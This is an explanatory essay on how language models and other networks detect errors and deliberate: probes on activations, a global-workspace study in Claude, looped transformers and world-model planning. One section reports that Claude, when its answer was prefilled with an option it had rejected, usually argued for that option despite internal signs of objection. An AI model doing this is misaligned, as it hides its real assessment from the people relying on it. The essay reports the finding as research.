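Like LeCun's formula, voting assumes that errors are independent, but here independence helps. If the model tends to make the same mistake every time it sees a particular position, more votes will only confirm it. In an early test, the model made 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice and never got the same move wrong both times. In the full puzzle, though, a few positions caused far more trouble than the rest, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by throwing out replies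 that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. The reasoning in long replies was often confused, and about 10% of replies over 700 tokens were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues had found that voting helped very little with running totals. Gemma did much worse with voting than with written reasoning, even when it took enough votes at each turn to use as many tokens. The two results are compatible because voting works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one, and without written reasoning Gemma couldn't reliably add even two words' numbers in one turn. Scale or training has to make the individual steps mostly right before this kind of scaffold can make the whole task reliable.

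The size of the steps matters too, because a model with 99% accuracy per move that has to produce 500 moves in one call gets them all right less than 1% of the time. The correct list is still more likely than any particular wrong one, so it should eventually win the vote, but the expected computation needed to collect enough matching lists rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Meyerson and colleagues could use single moves because Tower of Hanoi has a strategy that needs no memory beyond the previous move. The smallest disk moves one peg along on every other turn, and on the turns in between there is only one legal move that leaves it where it is. Apple's recursive algorithm solves the same puzzle but is much harder to split into single moves.

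Most tasks don't come with such a strategy. Finding the contradiction in GPT-2's unicorn story, for instance, requires connecting sentences that are some distance apart, so a system that discards the history after every step would miss it. Meyerson and colleagues have begun testing a version in which the model itself splits a problem into two simpler ones and votes on how to do it, and they call the results on multiplying large numbers promising. In the million-move run, however, the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step.

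## 2025 to 2026: signals of error and deliberation inside the networks

The experiments described so far test models by what they write. The human brain registers some mistakes before the person can report them, and researchers have looked for similar signals in a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute to predict the next token. Finding such a signal would not by itself show that a network checks for errors as a person does, because the network might not use the signal, or might use it differently.

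### Reading correctness from activations

The usual tool is a linear probe, a very small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations without changing the network. They have the model answer many questions, save the hidden state h at a chosen layer and token, and label each answer right or wrong. The probe then computes

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w contains one weight for each number in h, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to fit the labels. If the probe also works on new questions, the activations must contain some information about whether the answer is right.

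Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on versions of Mistral and Llama 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. How well the probes worked depended heavily on which token they read. In a sentence that names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes it, they work best on "Hartford". Success was measured by AUC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes on one Mistral model scored 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on maths, while asking the same model whether its answer was true scored at most 0.74 and 0.60.

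Part of this signal probably reflects how likely the model was to get that sort of question right, rather than detection of a mistake. A probe applied at the end of the question, before Mistral had written anything, already scored 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on maths.

Another experiment avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same question. Mistral answered each question 30 times, and the probe picked the answer it rated most likely correct. This raised accuracy on all three tasks tested, by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions where Mistral had shown no preference for the right answer. So Mistral often gave a wrong answer even though its activations contained information that favoured the right one. But the probe had learned from an answer key which activation patterns go with correct answers. The network would need another way to learn to read its own activations, which reinforcement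 learning might in principle provide.

These probes are not general error detectors, which would have to work on any subject. When Orgad and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, using ten datasets in all, the probes usually beat guessing but rarely beat a simpler method that uses only the probabilities the model gave its own tokens. They transferred better between tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions.

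Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, tried probes on reasoning models, which often reach several answers before settling on one. They cut each chain of thought at words such as "wait" and "double-check", marked the answer in each piece, and trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of the piece. These are the AUC scores for an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1:

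| Probe trained on | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

A probe trained on one kind of maths problem works well on another kind but poorly on logic puzzles. A probe trained on logic puzzles transfers better to maths, though its confidence estimates there are off by nearly 20 percentage points on average.

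The same probing method did much worse on an ordinary Llama chat model of the same size and architecture, which suggests that training on long reasoning strengthened the signal. The comparison isn't perfect, since the two models wrote different solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also report that their probe could predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece of reasoning and 79% at the end. But about 77% of the answers were right, so always guessing "right" would be about as accurate as the probe at its best. The AUC scores are not inflated by this imbalance between right and wrong answers.

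One experiment tested whether the model was using the signal by stopping its reasoning as soon as the probe gave an answer at least an 85% chance of being correct. The model then wrote about 24% fewer tokens, and its accuracy on MATH barely changed, at 88.2% compared with 88.6%. With a threshold of 90%, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no change in accuracy. Without early stopping, the model evidently kept rechecking answers that its activations already marked as very probably right. The experiment didn't measure how often the model ignores a sign that its answer is wrong.

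### The right sum in the wrong place

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, found a more specific reason why a model can miss an error it has the information to catch. They gave four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters solutions to word problems and asked whether each solution was valid. For example, if Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, the solution gives the sum, 5 + 8 = 13, and then concludes that Jane has 13 apples.

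When only one of the two 13s was changed to a wrong number, such as 16, three of the models judged 86% to 99% of cases correctly, and the fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, about 60%. When both were changed to 16, Qwen's score fell to 12%, and the other models also had serious trouble. Yet all four models gave the right answer every time they had to complete the sum themselves.

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the circuit behind the models' verdicts, meaning the components and connections that produce them. The basic technique is to save a network's activations while it processes a faulty solution, then run it on a correct one and replace one component's activations with the saved ones. If the verdict shifts towards "invalid", that component helps to detect the error. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so they used a faster approximation. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were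 enough to reproduce the models' verdicts.

The circuit depends heavily on what the researchers call consistency heads, parts of the attention mechanism that respond strongly when the digits in the conclusion match those in the sum. A solution with 16 in both places passes the check. When they replaced the activations of just six such heads with ones saved from a solution with a detectable error, Qwen began to reject solutions it had accepted.

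The network makes the comparison in its middle layers, but a linear probe could read the correct sum, 13, only from the higher layers. In the conflict account of human error detection, both answers are active at once. The network also represents both numbers, but the correct sum appears only after the comparison is over.

To make the late result available earlier, Bertolazzi and colleagues added Qwen's hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the solutions with two matching errors improved by around 81% (apparently percentage points), and the model remained about as good at detecting single errors. An ordinary transformer has no such path from a late layer to an early one, but writing the sum out again should have a similar effect, because once the model has written "5 + 8 = 13", it only needs to compare digits to reject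 16.

These are small models adding single digits, and the approximation may have missed parts of the circuit. The errors also came from a template. If a model itself miscalculates the sum as 16, its higher layers contain no correct sum for the repair to bring forward. Wu and colleagues met the same difficulty when they trained models on planted mistakes.

### A workspace for deliberate steps

Comparing two numbers is a quick check. Constantin's "effortful attention" also involves keeping a result in mind and using it for something else. Global workspace theory explains this ability by describing the brain as many specialised processes that run in parallel, mostly outside awareness. In this theory, a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these processes can read. The workspace has limited space, so contents compete to enter it. Step-by-step reasoning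 needs the workspace, according to the theory, while well-practised skills can run without it.

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported something similar in Claude, mostly in Sonnet 4.5. They started from the idea that people can usually put the contents of the workspace into words, and looked for activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

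J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The fraction measures how much the final layer at position t′ changes after a small change in layer ℓ at position t, where t′ is t or a later position. They averaged this over a thousand prompts to separate a general readiness to output a word from the word's use in one context. Multiplying a hidden state by J(ℓ) and converting the result to word scores in the usual way gives a ranked list of words. They call this method the Jacobian lens, and the activations that can be built from a few of its word patterns the J-space.

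The lens often showed words that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model had to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. On the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers.

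A probe might find "spider" in many places that don't affect the answer, so the researchers split each intermediate idea into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the J-space fixed. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe can give that the network uses the information.

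### What ran without the workspace

In the most interesting result for Constantin's distinction, Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a Spanish passage and swapped its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French." When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence. Results were similar across eight passages.

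So at least one kind of anomaly detection doesn't depend on the workspace, much as a fluent speaker notices a grammatical error without trying. Claude's line breaking, the mechanism Alexander had cited, didn't depend on it either, since Claude could break lines at the right width with no number words in the J-space. But when Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer.

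The researchers also suppressed the ten strongest J-space patterns at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, Sonnet's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice exams, judging whether a review was positive, and finding an answer in a given passage, but it fell sharply on translation, summaries, analogies, and trivia without answer options.

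Suppression hurt GSM8K performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in the workspace. This explanation fits the theoretical work on chain of thought.

This division between automatic and deliberate tasks only partly matches the human one. Most people would find translation harder work than spotting a positive review, but a bilingual person might do either without thinking. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that independence from the J-space could define "automatic" for a language model. If we accept that, automatic tasks run without the J-space by definition, so this is no longer a discovery.

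### Objections the model doesn't voice

Some of the words in the J-space look like reactions to the model's own output. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, and then started its answer with the option it had previously rejected. "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, but in 88% of these cases the model still argued for the option it had been given. When they started its answer with a wrong fact, such as the wrong capital city, or an obviously wrong account of someone else's preference, it almost always corrected itself or stopped, and argued for the error only 3% of the time.

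The internal signs of conflict therefore don't determine how the model responds to them. Words such as "false" and "although" also appeared after factual errors when the model had only been pretrained on text, so next-token prediction alone can apparently produce some signal of this kind. But the researchers had inserted these errors into the model's answer, and the self-correction blind spot shows that models can catch an error from outside and miss the same error in their own work.

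In another example, the model had to copy a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge appeared in the lens anyway, and so did "damn". Across 40 topics, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials with the finished model and 30% with the version before chat training. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret this as the model registering its failure. They acknowledge that the instruction might have prompted "damn" whether or not the model failed. Because the model almost always failed, they had few successes to compare.

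The researchers don't claim that Claude has everything the theory describes. In the brain, the workspace sends information back through recurrent loops, whereas a transformer passes it forward through the layers. They also found no clearly separate specialised modules. The lens covers only ideas that correspond to a single token, and swapping one country, month, animal or number for another gave the expected answer in only 76 of 192 trials. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

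Outside checks have been limited. The main results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, whose parameters it doesn't publish. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, wrote one of the responses in Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say that Anthropic's report changed during their exchanges, partly because of their questions. They were therefore expert reviewers who did not test the work independently. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and says the findings neither demonstrate subjective experience nor rule it out.

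### Thinking time in models and people

De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that the length of a reasoning model's chain of thought predicts how long people take to respond, both for individual problems within a task and for whole tasks. MIT News reports that arithmetic took the least effort for both people and models, and that puzzles from ARC, the family of tests that o3 had done well on, took the most.

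The match suggests that people and models find similar problems demanding, but almost any step-by-step method takes longer on problems that need more steps, so the two could still be solving them in different ways. De Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, who led the research, don't claim that the models recreate human intelligence, and they still want to know whether models represent information as the brain does.

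Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found that five reasoning models and a group of people all took longer on harder problems. Among attempts at the same problem, however, the models used more tokens when they got it wrong than when they got it right, while people spent less time when they got it wrong.

A person may quickly give the wrong answer of "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball question because it feels complete. A reasoning model that answers wrongly may have searched for a long time without finding anything that worked, and DeepSeek's published method, at least, gave R1-Zero no reward for giving up early. Long chains of reasoning also leave more room for mistakes, so the extra tokens could help cause the wrong answer as well as reflect difficulty. Either way, a model can match people's average thinking times but differ in when it stops.

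## 2025 to 2026: networks that repeat their layers before answering

When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied a result from one of Qwen's late layers back to an early one, the network detected arithmetic errors it had missed. Looped transformers have such a path built in because they run some of their layers more than once before producing each token.

### How a looped transformer works

In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) tested a typical design. Two opening layers turn the text into hidden states. A shared block of four layers then updates those states four times, taking its previous output as input each time it repeats. Two closing layers turn the final state into a prediction of the next token. The network stores 8 layers but runs 2 + 4 × 4 + 2 = 20 layers per token, counting repeats.

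Before each pass, a small extra layer mixes the current state h with the output of the opening layers, e, which stays the same throughout:

h(t+1) = block(W · [e, h(t)])

W is a learned matrix. This step, called input injection, supplies the question again at every pass. When Schwethelm and colleagues removed it, their network failed to train, although some other looped models work without it.

People describe looping as silent deliberation because the network can work on an intermediate result several times before it outputs a word. Unlike a written token, a loop passes on the network's whole state, and a later pass can overwrite a mistake in it. But each pass takes as much computing as running the same number of new layers, and nobody can read the hidden states as they would a chain of thought.

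### From the Universal Transformer to Ouro

Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with the Universal Transformer, which reused its layers and could vary the number of repetitions for each position in the text. According to *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026), the approach then received little attention until researchers revived it in models with billions of parameters.

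Jonas Geiping and colleagues released one such network, Huginn, in February 2025. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could later choose how long the model computes. They reported that more loops raised its scores on reasoning tests, sometimes dramatically, up to about as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model uses.

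Ouro, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released that October, has no separate opening or closing layers and runs its whole stack four times. They trained versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters on 7.7 trillion tokens and reported that these matched ordinary models with up to 12 billion parameters. They credited this to better use of knowledge, since the looped models didn't store more facts. However, running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes about as much computation per token as running 10 billion once. The comparison therefore shows a large saving in memory but a much smaller one, if any, in computation.

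Both models are far smaller than frontier models. Recent papers on looping don't name a frontier model that uses it, and the leading companies publish little about the design of their strongest systems. A claim that one of those systems loops its layers is therefore a rumour unless the developer confirms it.

### Feeding back a state instead of a word

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta described in December 2024, is another method for reasoning without writing out the steps. The model feeds its final hidden state back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. After a few of these "continuous thoughts", it goes back to writing words.

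Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then replaced the written steps with hidden states a few at a time. On a test that requires searching for a path through a web of logical statements, the resulting model, Coconut, scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for a model that wrote out its steps. They thought a hidden state could keep several possible next steps open, while a written step commits the model to one. But on the GSM8K maths problems, Coconut scored 34.1%, compared with 42.9% for the model with written steps. Replacing written steps with hidden states seems to have helped with search more than with ordinary calculation, at least in a model this small.

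### Tiny networks on the ARC puzzles

In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million parameters and was not trained on ordinary text. It has two modules, loosely modelled on fast and slow processes in the brain. The fast module updates its state several times while the slow module's state stays fixed, then the slow module updates once and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzles on which o3 had done well. On puzzles that ARC Prize keeps private, HRM scored 32%, and on the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2%.

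ARC Prize then removed parts of the system to see which mattered. An ordinary transformer of the same size came within about five points of HRM, so the two-speed design contributed little. A less publicised outer loop, which feeds the network's result back in to be refined, contributed much more, especially when it was also used during training. HRM had also trained on the worked examples that come with each test puzzle. When those were the only puzzles in its training set, it still scored 31% on the public test, compared with 41% for the full version. Most of its skill therefore came from practising on the puzzles it would face.

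Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau at Samsung simplified the design in October 2025. Her Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state, updates the working state several times, and then revises the draft. She reported 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

The two-state idea hasn't clearly helped language models. *Towards Looped Models Done Right* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared one-state and two-state looped models with the same number of parameters, training data and number of passes. The second state raised scores by more than a point on three tests and lowered them by more than a point on three others. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, the score fell from 29.2% to 22.0%. Both states shared one block of layers, as in the Tiny Recursive Model, so separate modules like HRM's might do better.

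In January 2026, Zirui Ren and Ziming Liu examined whether HRM reasons at all in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* They found that it could fail a Sudoku puzzle with a single empty cell. On harder puzzles, its answers stayed wrong for several steps and then suddenly became right, rather than improving steadily. Sometimes it got stuck on a wrong answer. Ren and Liu concluded that HRM was guessing, and improved it by making its guesses better and more numerous. They trained it on more varied data, altered the puzzles in ways that don't change the solution, and combined several saved versions of the network. Accuracy on very hard Sudoku puzzles rose from 54.5% to 96.9%.

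HRM could still get stuck on Sudoku, even though the puzzle has simple rules for spotting a wrong answer and the network had many passes in which to apply them. This shows that repeating layers gives a network the chance to check its work but doesn't ensure that it learns to.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm and colleagues measured how much a language model gains from repeating layers instead of having new ones. They trained 116 models that ran their shared block one, two, four or eight times, where one means an ordinary transformer. As the number of repetitions went up, the block got shorter, so that every model ran 20 layers per token. They then fitted a single formula to the loss, the penalty for poor predictions:

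L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^−α + B · D^−β

N_once is the number of parameters in the layers that run once, N_rec the number in the shared block, r the number of repetitions and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that scaling cannot remove, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The important number, φ, measures how much the repetitions help. If φ is 1, running a block four times is as good as having four different blocks, while if φ is 0, the three extra runs add nothing.

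The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a plausible range of 0.41 to 0.53. For example, an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters has 50 million per layer. The looped version with four repetitions stores 8 layers, or about 410 million parameters including the injection layer. Four of the 8 layers run once. The other four run four times, and each counts as 4^0.46, or about 1.89 layers. The total is 4 + 4 × 1.89, or about 11.6 layers' worth of parameters. The looped model therefore predicts text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but takes as much compute to train as the one with 1 billion.

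So looping saved memory but used computing less efficiently, at least for predicting text. The gap didn't close in the one larger test, where Schwethelm and colleagues trained a looped model and an ordinary one with about 20 times the most computing used in the main experiment. The looped model trailed by 0.061, within the range of 0.05 to 0.08 they had found before.

These models are small, the largest with about 1.1 billion parameters, and none repeated its block more than eight times. The exponent also depends on the design. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave the loop two parallel hidden states and let the network learn how to mix them between passes, φ rose to 0.65. By the same arithmetic, the 410-million-parameter model would match one with about 690 million. But they didn't give the ordinary model a similar upgrade, so the comparison probably makes looping look somewhat better than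 it is.

A common shortcut had the opposite effect. Developers often save computing by adjusting the parameters according to only the last few passes. This let the models train on about 30% more text with the same amount of computing, which lowered their loss even though each repetition contributed less, with φ falling to 0.38.

### Reasoning and stored knowledge

Predicting average web text may be the wrong test of a design meant for reasoning. Schwethelm and colleagues cite Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues (2025), who compared looped and ordinary models trained with the same amount of compute. The looped models were worse at prediction and recalling facts, but matched or beat the ordinary models on reasoning tests. In their own experiments, Schwethelm and colleagues found that looping was less of a disadvantage on reading comprehension, where φ was 0.71, than on prediction. On maths word problems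 and simple reasoning tasks, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance, and they call the question unresolved.

Larger experiments by Huang and colleagues give a clearer answer. They trained several models on 336 billion tokens each. The first three rows below store 730 million parameters, and the last stores 2.9 billion:

| Design | Layers stored | Layers run | GSM8K | MATH500 | Trivia |
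|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28 | 28 | 29.1% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Whole stack run 4 times, as in Ouro | 28 | 112 | 55.0% | 20.8% | 28.5% |
| Middle block run 8 times | 28 | 112 | 62.0% | 32.8% | 28.6% |
| Ordinary | 112 | 112 | 64.2% | 47.6% | 38.8% |

Repeating the middle block recovered 94% of the difference between the small and large ordinary models on GSM8K and 57% on MATH500, but only 25% on trivia. This is what one would expect if facts need parameters to store them, while working through a problem mostly needs more steps. It also makes a difference which layers repeat. The middle-block design beat the Ouro-style one by 12 points on MATH500, perhaps because separate layers handled reading the question and wording the answer. (Adding input injection helped with programming and with following examples, but lowered both maths scores by about three points.)

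The large ordinary model still scored highest in all three columns, and it used no more computing to run than the looped ones. Huang and colleagues then repeated the comparison with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and uses only a couple for each token. A looped model that stored 8 billion parameters scored 83.6% on GSM8K, and an ordinary one that stored 32 billion and used the same amount of computing scored 80.8%. They tied on MATH500 at 53.4%, while the ordinary model led by 8 points on trivia and scored higher on seven of the ten tests overall. Huang and colleagues trained each model only once, so a lead of two or three points could be luck. In both sets of models, though, looping helped much more with reasoning than with recall.

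### What each pass computes

A looped model that reasons better might be working through a problem one stage at a time, or it might just be a deep network that uses less memory. Sesodia and colleagues tried to tell these apart with a task whose intermediate steps are known. The prompt lists, in scrambled order, the arrows that join 16 numbered points into a ring, and the model must output the point a walker reaches after a given number of moves. In one example, a walker starts at 3, passes through 11, 6 and 2, and reaches 9 on the fourth move.

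They compared a network that ran a block of four layers eight times with an ordinary network that had 32 different layers and eight times as many parameters. The looped network learned the task in all five training runs, and the ordinary one in none. When they lowered the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters, the ordinary network succeeded in four runs out of five. Looping therefore made the method easier to learn, but an ordinary network could learn one too.

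The two networks solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues trained linear probes to read each stop on the walk from the networks' hidden states. In the looped network, the stops became readable one after another, a few layers apart. The researchers confirmed that its answer depended on these stops by replacing its state partway through with one from a walk that started elsewhere. In the ordinary network, the probes could read nothing beyond the starting point for the first 25 layers, and then the whole walk became readable within about five layers.

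The looped network comes close to silent step-by-step reasoning, but it has only 3.2 million parameters and learned only one task. Sesodia and colleagues cite a study of Huginn's hidden states that found little evidence of a similar chain of steps. A language model with billions of parameters may use its passes in a less orderly way.

### Training a network to repair its own state

Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained a looped transformer to correct its own errors. Each problem is a list of linked equations. For instance, if x₇ = 20, x₄₂ = 2, and x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂, then x₂₃ is 22, and other variables depend on x₂₃ in turn. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 6 × 14 = 84 becomes 15. The model has to find every variable, and a single wrong value fails the whole problem.

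On the first pass, the network fills in the variables whose values the problem states. On the second, it works out those that depend only on the first group, and each later pass goes one level deeper. During training, the researchers gave it the correct value of every variable it should have worked out by that pass. They also made it choose a single number for each variable after each pass, instead of carrying forward a mixture of values. Without this step, small inaccuracies built up and the network did worse on long problems.

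To teach the network to repair mistakes, Altabaa and colleagues occasionally replaced some of the numbers in its state with random ones. The network then had to restore the right values while it continued with the next level. It learned to do this when the repeated block had four layers but gained nothing from the training when the block had two. They suggest that each pass needs extra depth to fix old errors before taking the next step.

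The training problems had at most 32 variables. By running more passes, the finished network solved nearly all problems of every size tested, up to 128 variables. An ordinary transformer trained to write out its steps coped with up to about 40 variables, then quickly got worse, mostly because of arithmetic errors. Repair training probably accounts for only a small part of the network's lead over the transformer, since in a separate analysis the best of several networks trained without it solved 99.98% of the larger problems.

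Differences between the settings could explain why this network recovered from corrupted values while Wu and colleagues' models, which learned to catch errors planted in written solutions, missed most of their own. A written mistake stays in the text and the model builds on it. In the loop, the original equations are available on every pass, so the network can recompute any value from them. If x₂₃ is wrong and x₁₀₁ depends on it, restoring x₂₃ on one pass lets the network correct x₁₀₁ on the next. Altabaa and colleagues also knew the right value of every variable at every stage, whereas nobody knows the right values for the hidden states of a language model reading an essay. They measured whether the network got the final answers right, not how many of its own mistakes it repaired. The experiment shows that a loop can learn to recover from corrupted values in a small setting with exact rules,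 but it leaves open whether the method would work on ordinary language.

### More passes, and when to stop

If looping is a form of deliberation, a model should do better when it gets more loops than usual. So far, extra loops have helped only up to a point. Huginn improved with more loops, but its training had included large numbers of them. Schwethelm and colleagues cite a study by Hayden Prairie and colleagues (2026) in which the benefit levelled off at about the average number of loops used in training. Ouro's developers also reported no gains beyond the number used in its training.

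Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that accuracy often peaks and then collapses as the network makes more passes. They traced the collapse to the step that rescales the hidden state to keep its numbers from getting too large. When this step was inside the block, the state grew with every pass until the network could no longer use it. Putting the step at the end of the block kept the state within bounds, but it settled on unhelpful values.

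Ideally, the network would reach a good answer and further passes would leave its state unchanged. Yang and colleagues therefore added a training penalty based on how much a small disturbance to the state grows from one pass to the next. If the disturbance shrinks each time, the state returns to where it was. They also varied the number of passes at random. On simple addition, accuracy then held up however long the network ran. On GSM8K, the smaller Ouro model's accuracy had dropped 20.47% from its peak by the eighth pass. With the new training it dropped 8.26%, and the peak itself rose by 4.01%. However, HRM's wrong Sudoku solutions were also stable, so stability doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

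Another difficulty is that most words don't need deliberation. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (You, Fu and colleagues, 2026) further trained an ordinary Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to loop. In an Ouro-style version with two passes, the second pass made almost no difference to the prediction for 52% of tokens and made it worse for 22%. The looped versions could also write long chains of thought, but they scored below the ordinary model on AIME problems when both used the same total computation.

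You and colleagues then added a small module that decides after each pass whether a token should get another. During training, they checked whether an extra pass improved the prediction of the correct next token, and taught the module to continue when the improvement was worthwhile. With at most two passes, the model averaged 40.6% over ten tests, compared with 37.7% for the ordinary model, and used 21% more computing per token. With up to eight passes, it averaged 42.5% and used 2.4 times the ordinary model's computing per token. On AIME, it scored about 3.4 points above the ordinary model's best result when both used equal total computing. The gains also appeared in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

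This module signals when a network should think hard, a function that De Neys wanted explained in people. It uses the network's current state and leading guesses to estimate whether more work will help, without needing the right answer. But it learned to predict when another pass would improve the next token, which is different from detecting that the last paragraph was wrong.

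## 2026: the programme to replace next-token prediction with world models

Looped language models still learn by predicting the next token, and Yann LeCun thinks that objective is itself the problem. In September 2026 he told students in Paris that language models aren't a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). His alternative, set out in the 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, centres on a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the machine takes a particular action.

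### Planning by predicting outcomes

LeCun's design has six modules. Perception turns sensor input into a description of the current state of the world. The world model predicts the next state, and the cost module scores each state, with higher scores for worse states. An actor proposes actions, a short-term memory stores states, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

The machine has two modes, which LeCun modelled on System 1 and System 2. In the reactive mode, the actor goes straight from the current state to an action. In the deliberate mode, the machine searches for the actions a₁ to a_T with the lowest total predicted cost:

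minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), where s(t) = W(s(t−1), a(t))

Here W is the world model, C is the cost module and s₀ is the current state.

Suppose a robot has to put a mug into a closed cupboard. It can open the door or push the mug forward. A state costs 10 if the mug is broken, 1 if it is intact but outside the cupboard, and 0 if it is safely inside. There are four plans with two actions:

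| Plan | Predicted states | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push, push | Broken, broken | 20 |
| Push, open | Broken, broken | 20 |
| Open, open | Outside, outside | 2 |
| Open, push | Outside, inside | 1 |

The robot predicts that pushing the mug against the closed cupboard door would break it, so it opens the door first. A reactive robot that had learned to push mugs into open cupboards might have broken the mug.

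Real movements vary continuously, so a robot can't list every plan. LeCun wanted all the modules to be differentiable, which would let the robot calculate how a small change to each action would change the total cost, then adjust its plan to reduce it. Successful plans can also train the reactive mode, much as practice makes a skill automatic.

This design would build error-checking into the architecture by having a separate module score each predicted outcome. But if the world model wrongly predicts that the mug will pass through the door, the total score won't reveal the mistake. The robot can detect it only by acting and then observing the result.

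### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel wastes computation on unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) avoids this. An encoder turns each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the network learns to predict the embedding of a hidden part of the input.

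*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example, a video model from Meta. The model's encoder has about a billion parameters and learned from more than a million hours of internet video. During training, the network had to predict the embeddings of patches missing from the videos.

A network trained to predict video embeddings can give every video the same embedding, which makes all its predictions correct but useless. Researchers call this collapse. V-JEPA 2 prevents it by taking the target embeddings from a copy of the encoder that is updated slowly and isn't adjusted directly by the prediction error.

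Assran and colleagues then kept the encoder fixed and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This network predicts the embedding of the next frame from the current frame and a movement of the arm. The videos had no task or reward labels.

### Robot arms that plan

To give the robot a task, the researchers show it a picture of the goal. The cost of a plan is the distance between the embedding it should lead to and the embedding of the goal picture:

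cost(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; current state) − z_goal‖₁

P is the trained predictor and z_goal is the goal embedding. In one set of tests, the software tried 800 random plans, kept the best ones, and tried new plans similar to them, repeating this for ten rounds. The arm made the first movement of the best plan, and then the software took a new picture and planned again. Choosing each action took 16 seconds.

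Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training videos, with ten attempts at each task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns by imitating demonstrations:

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
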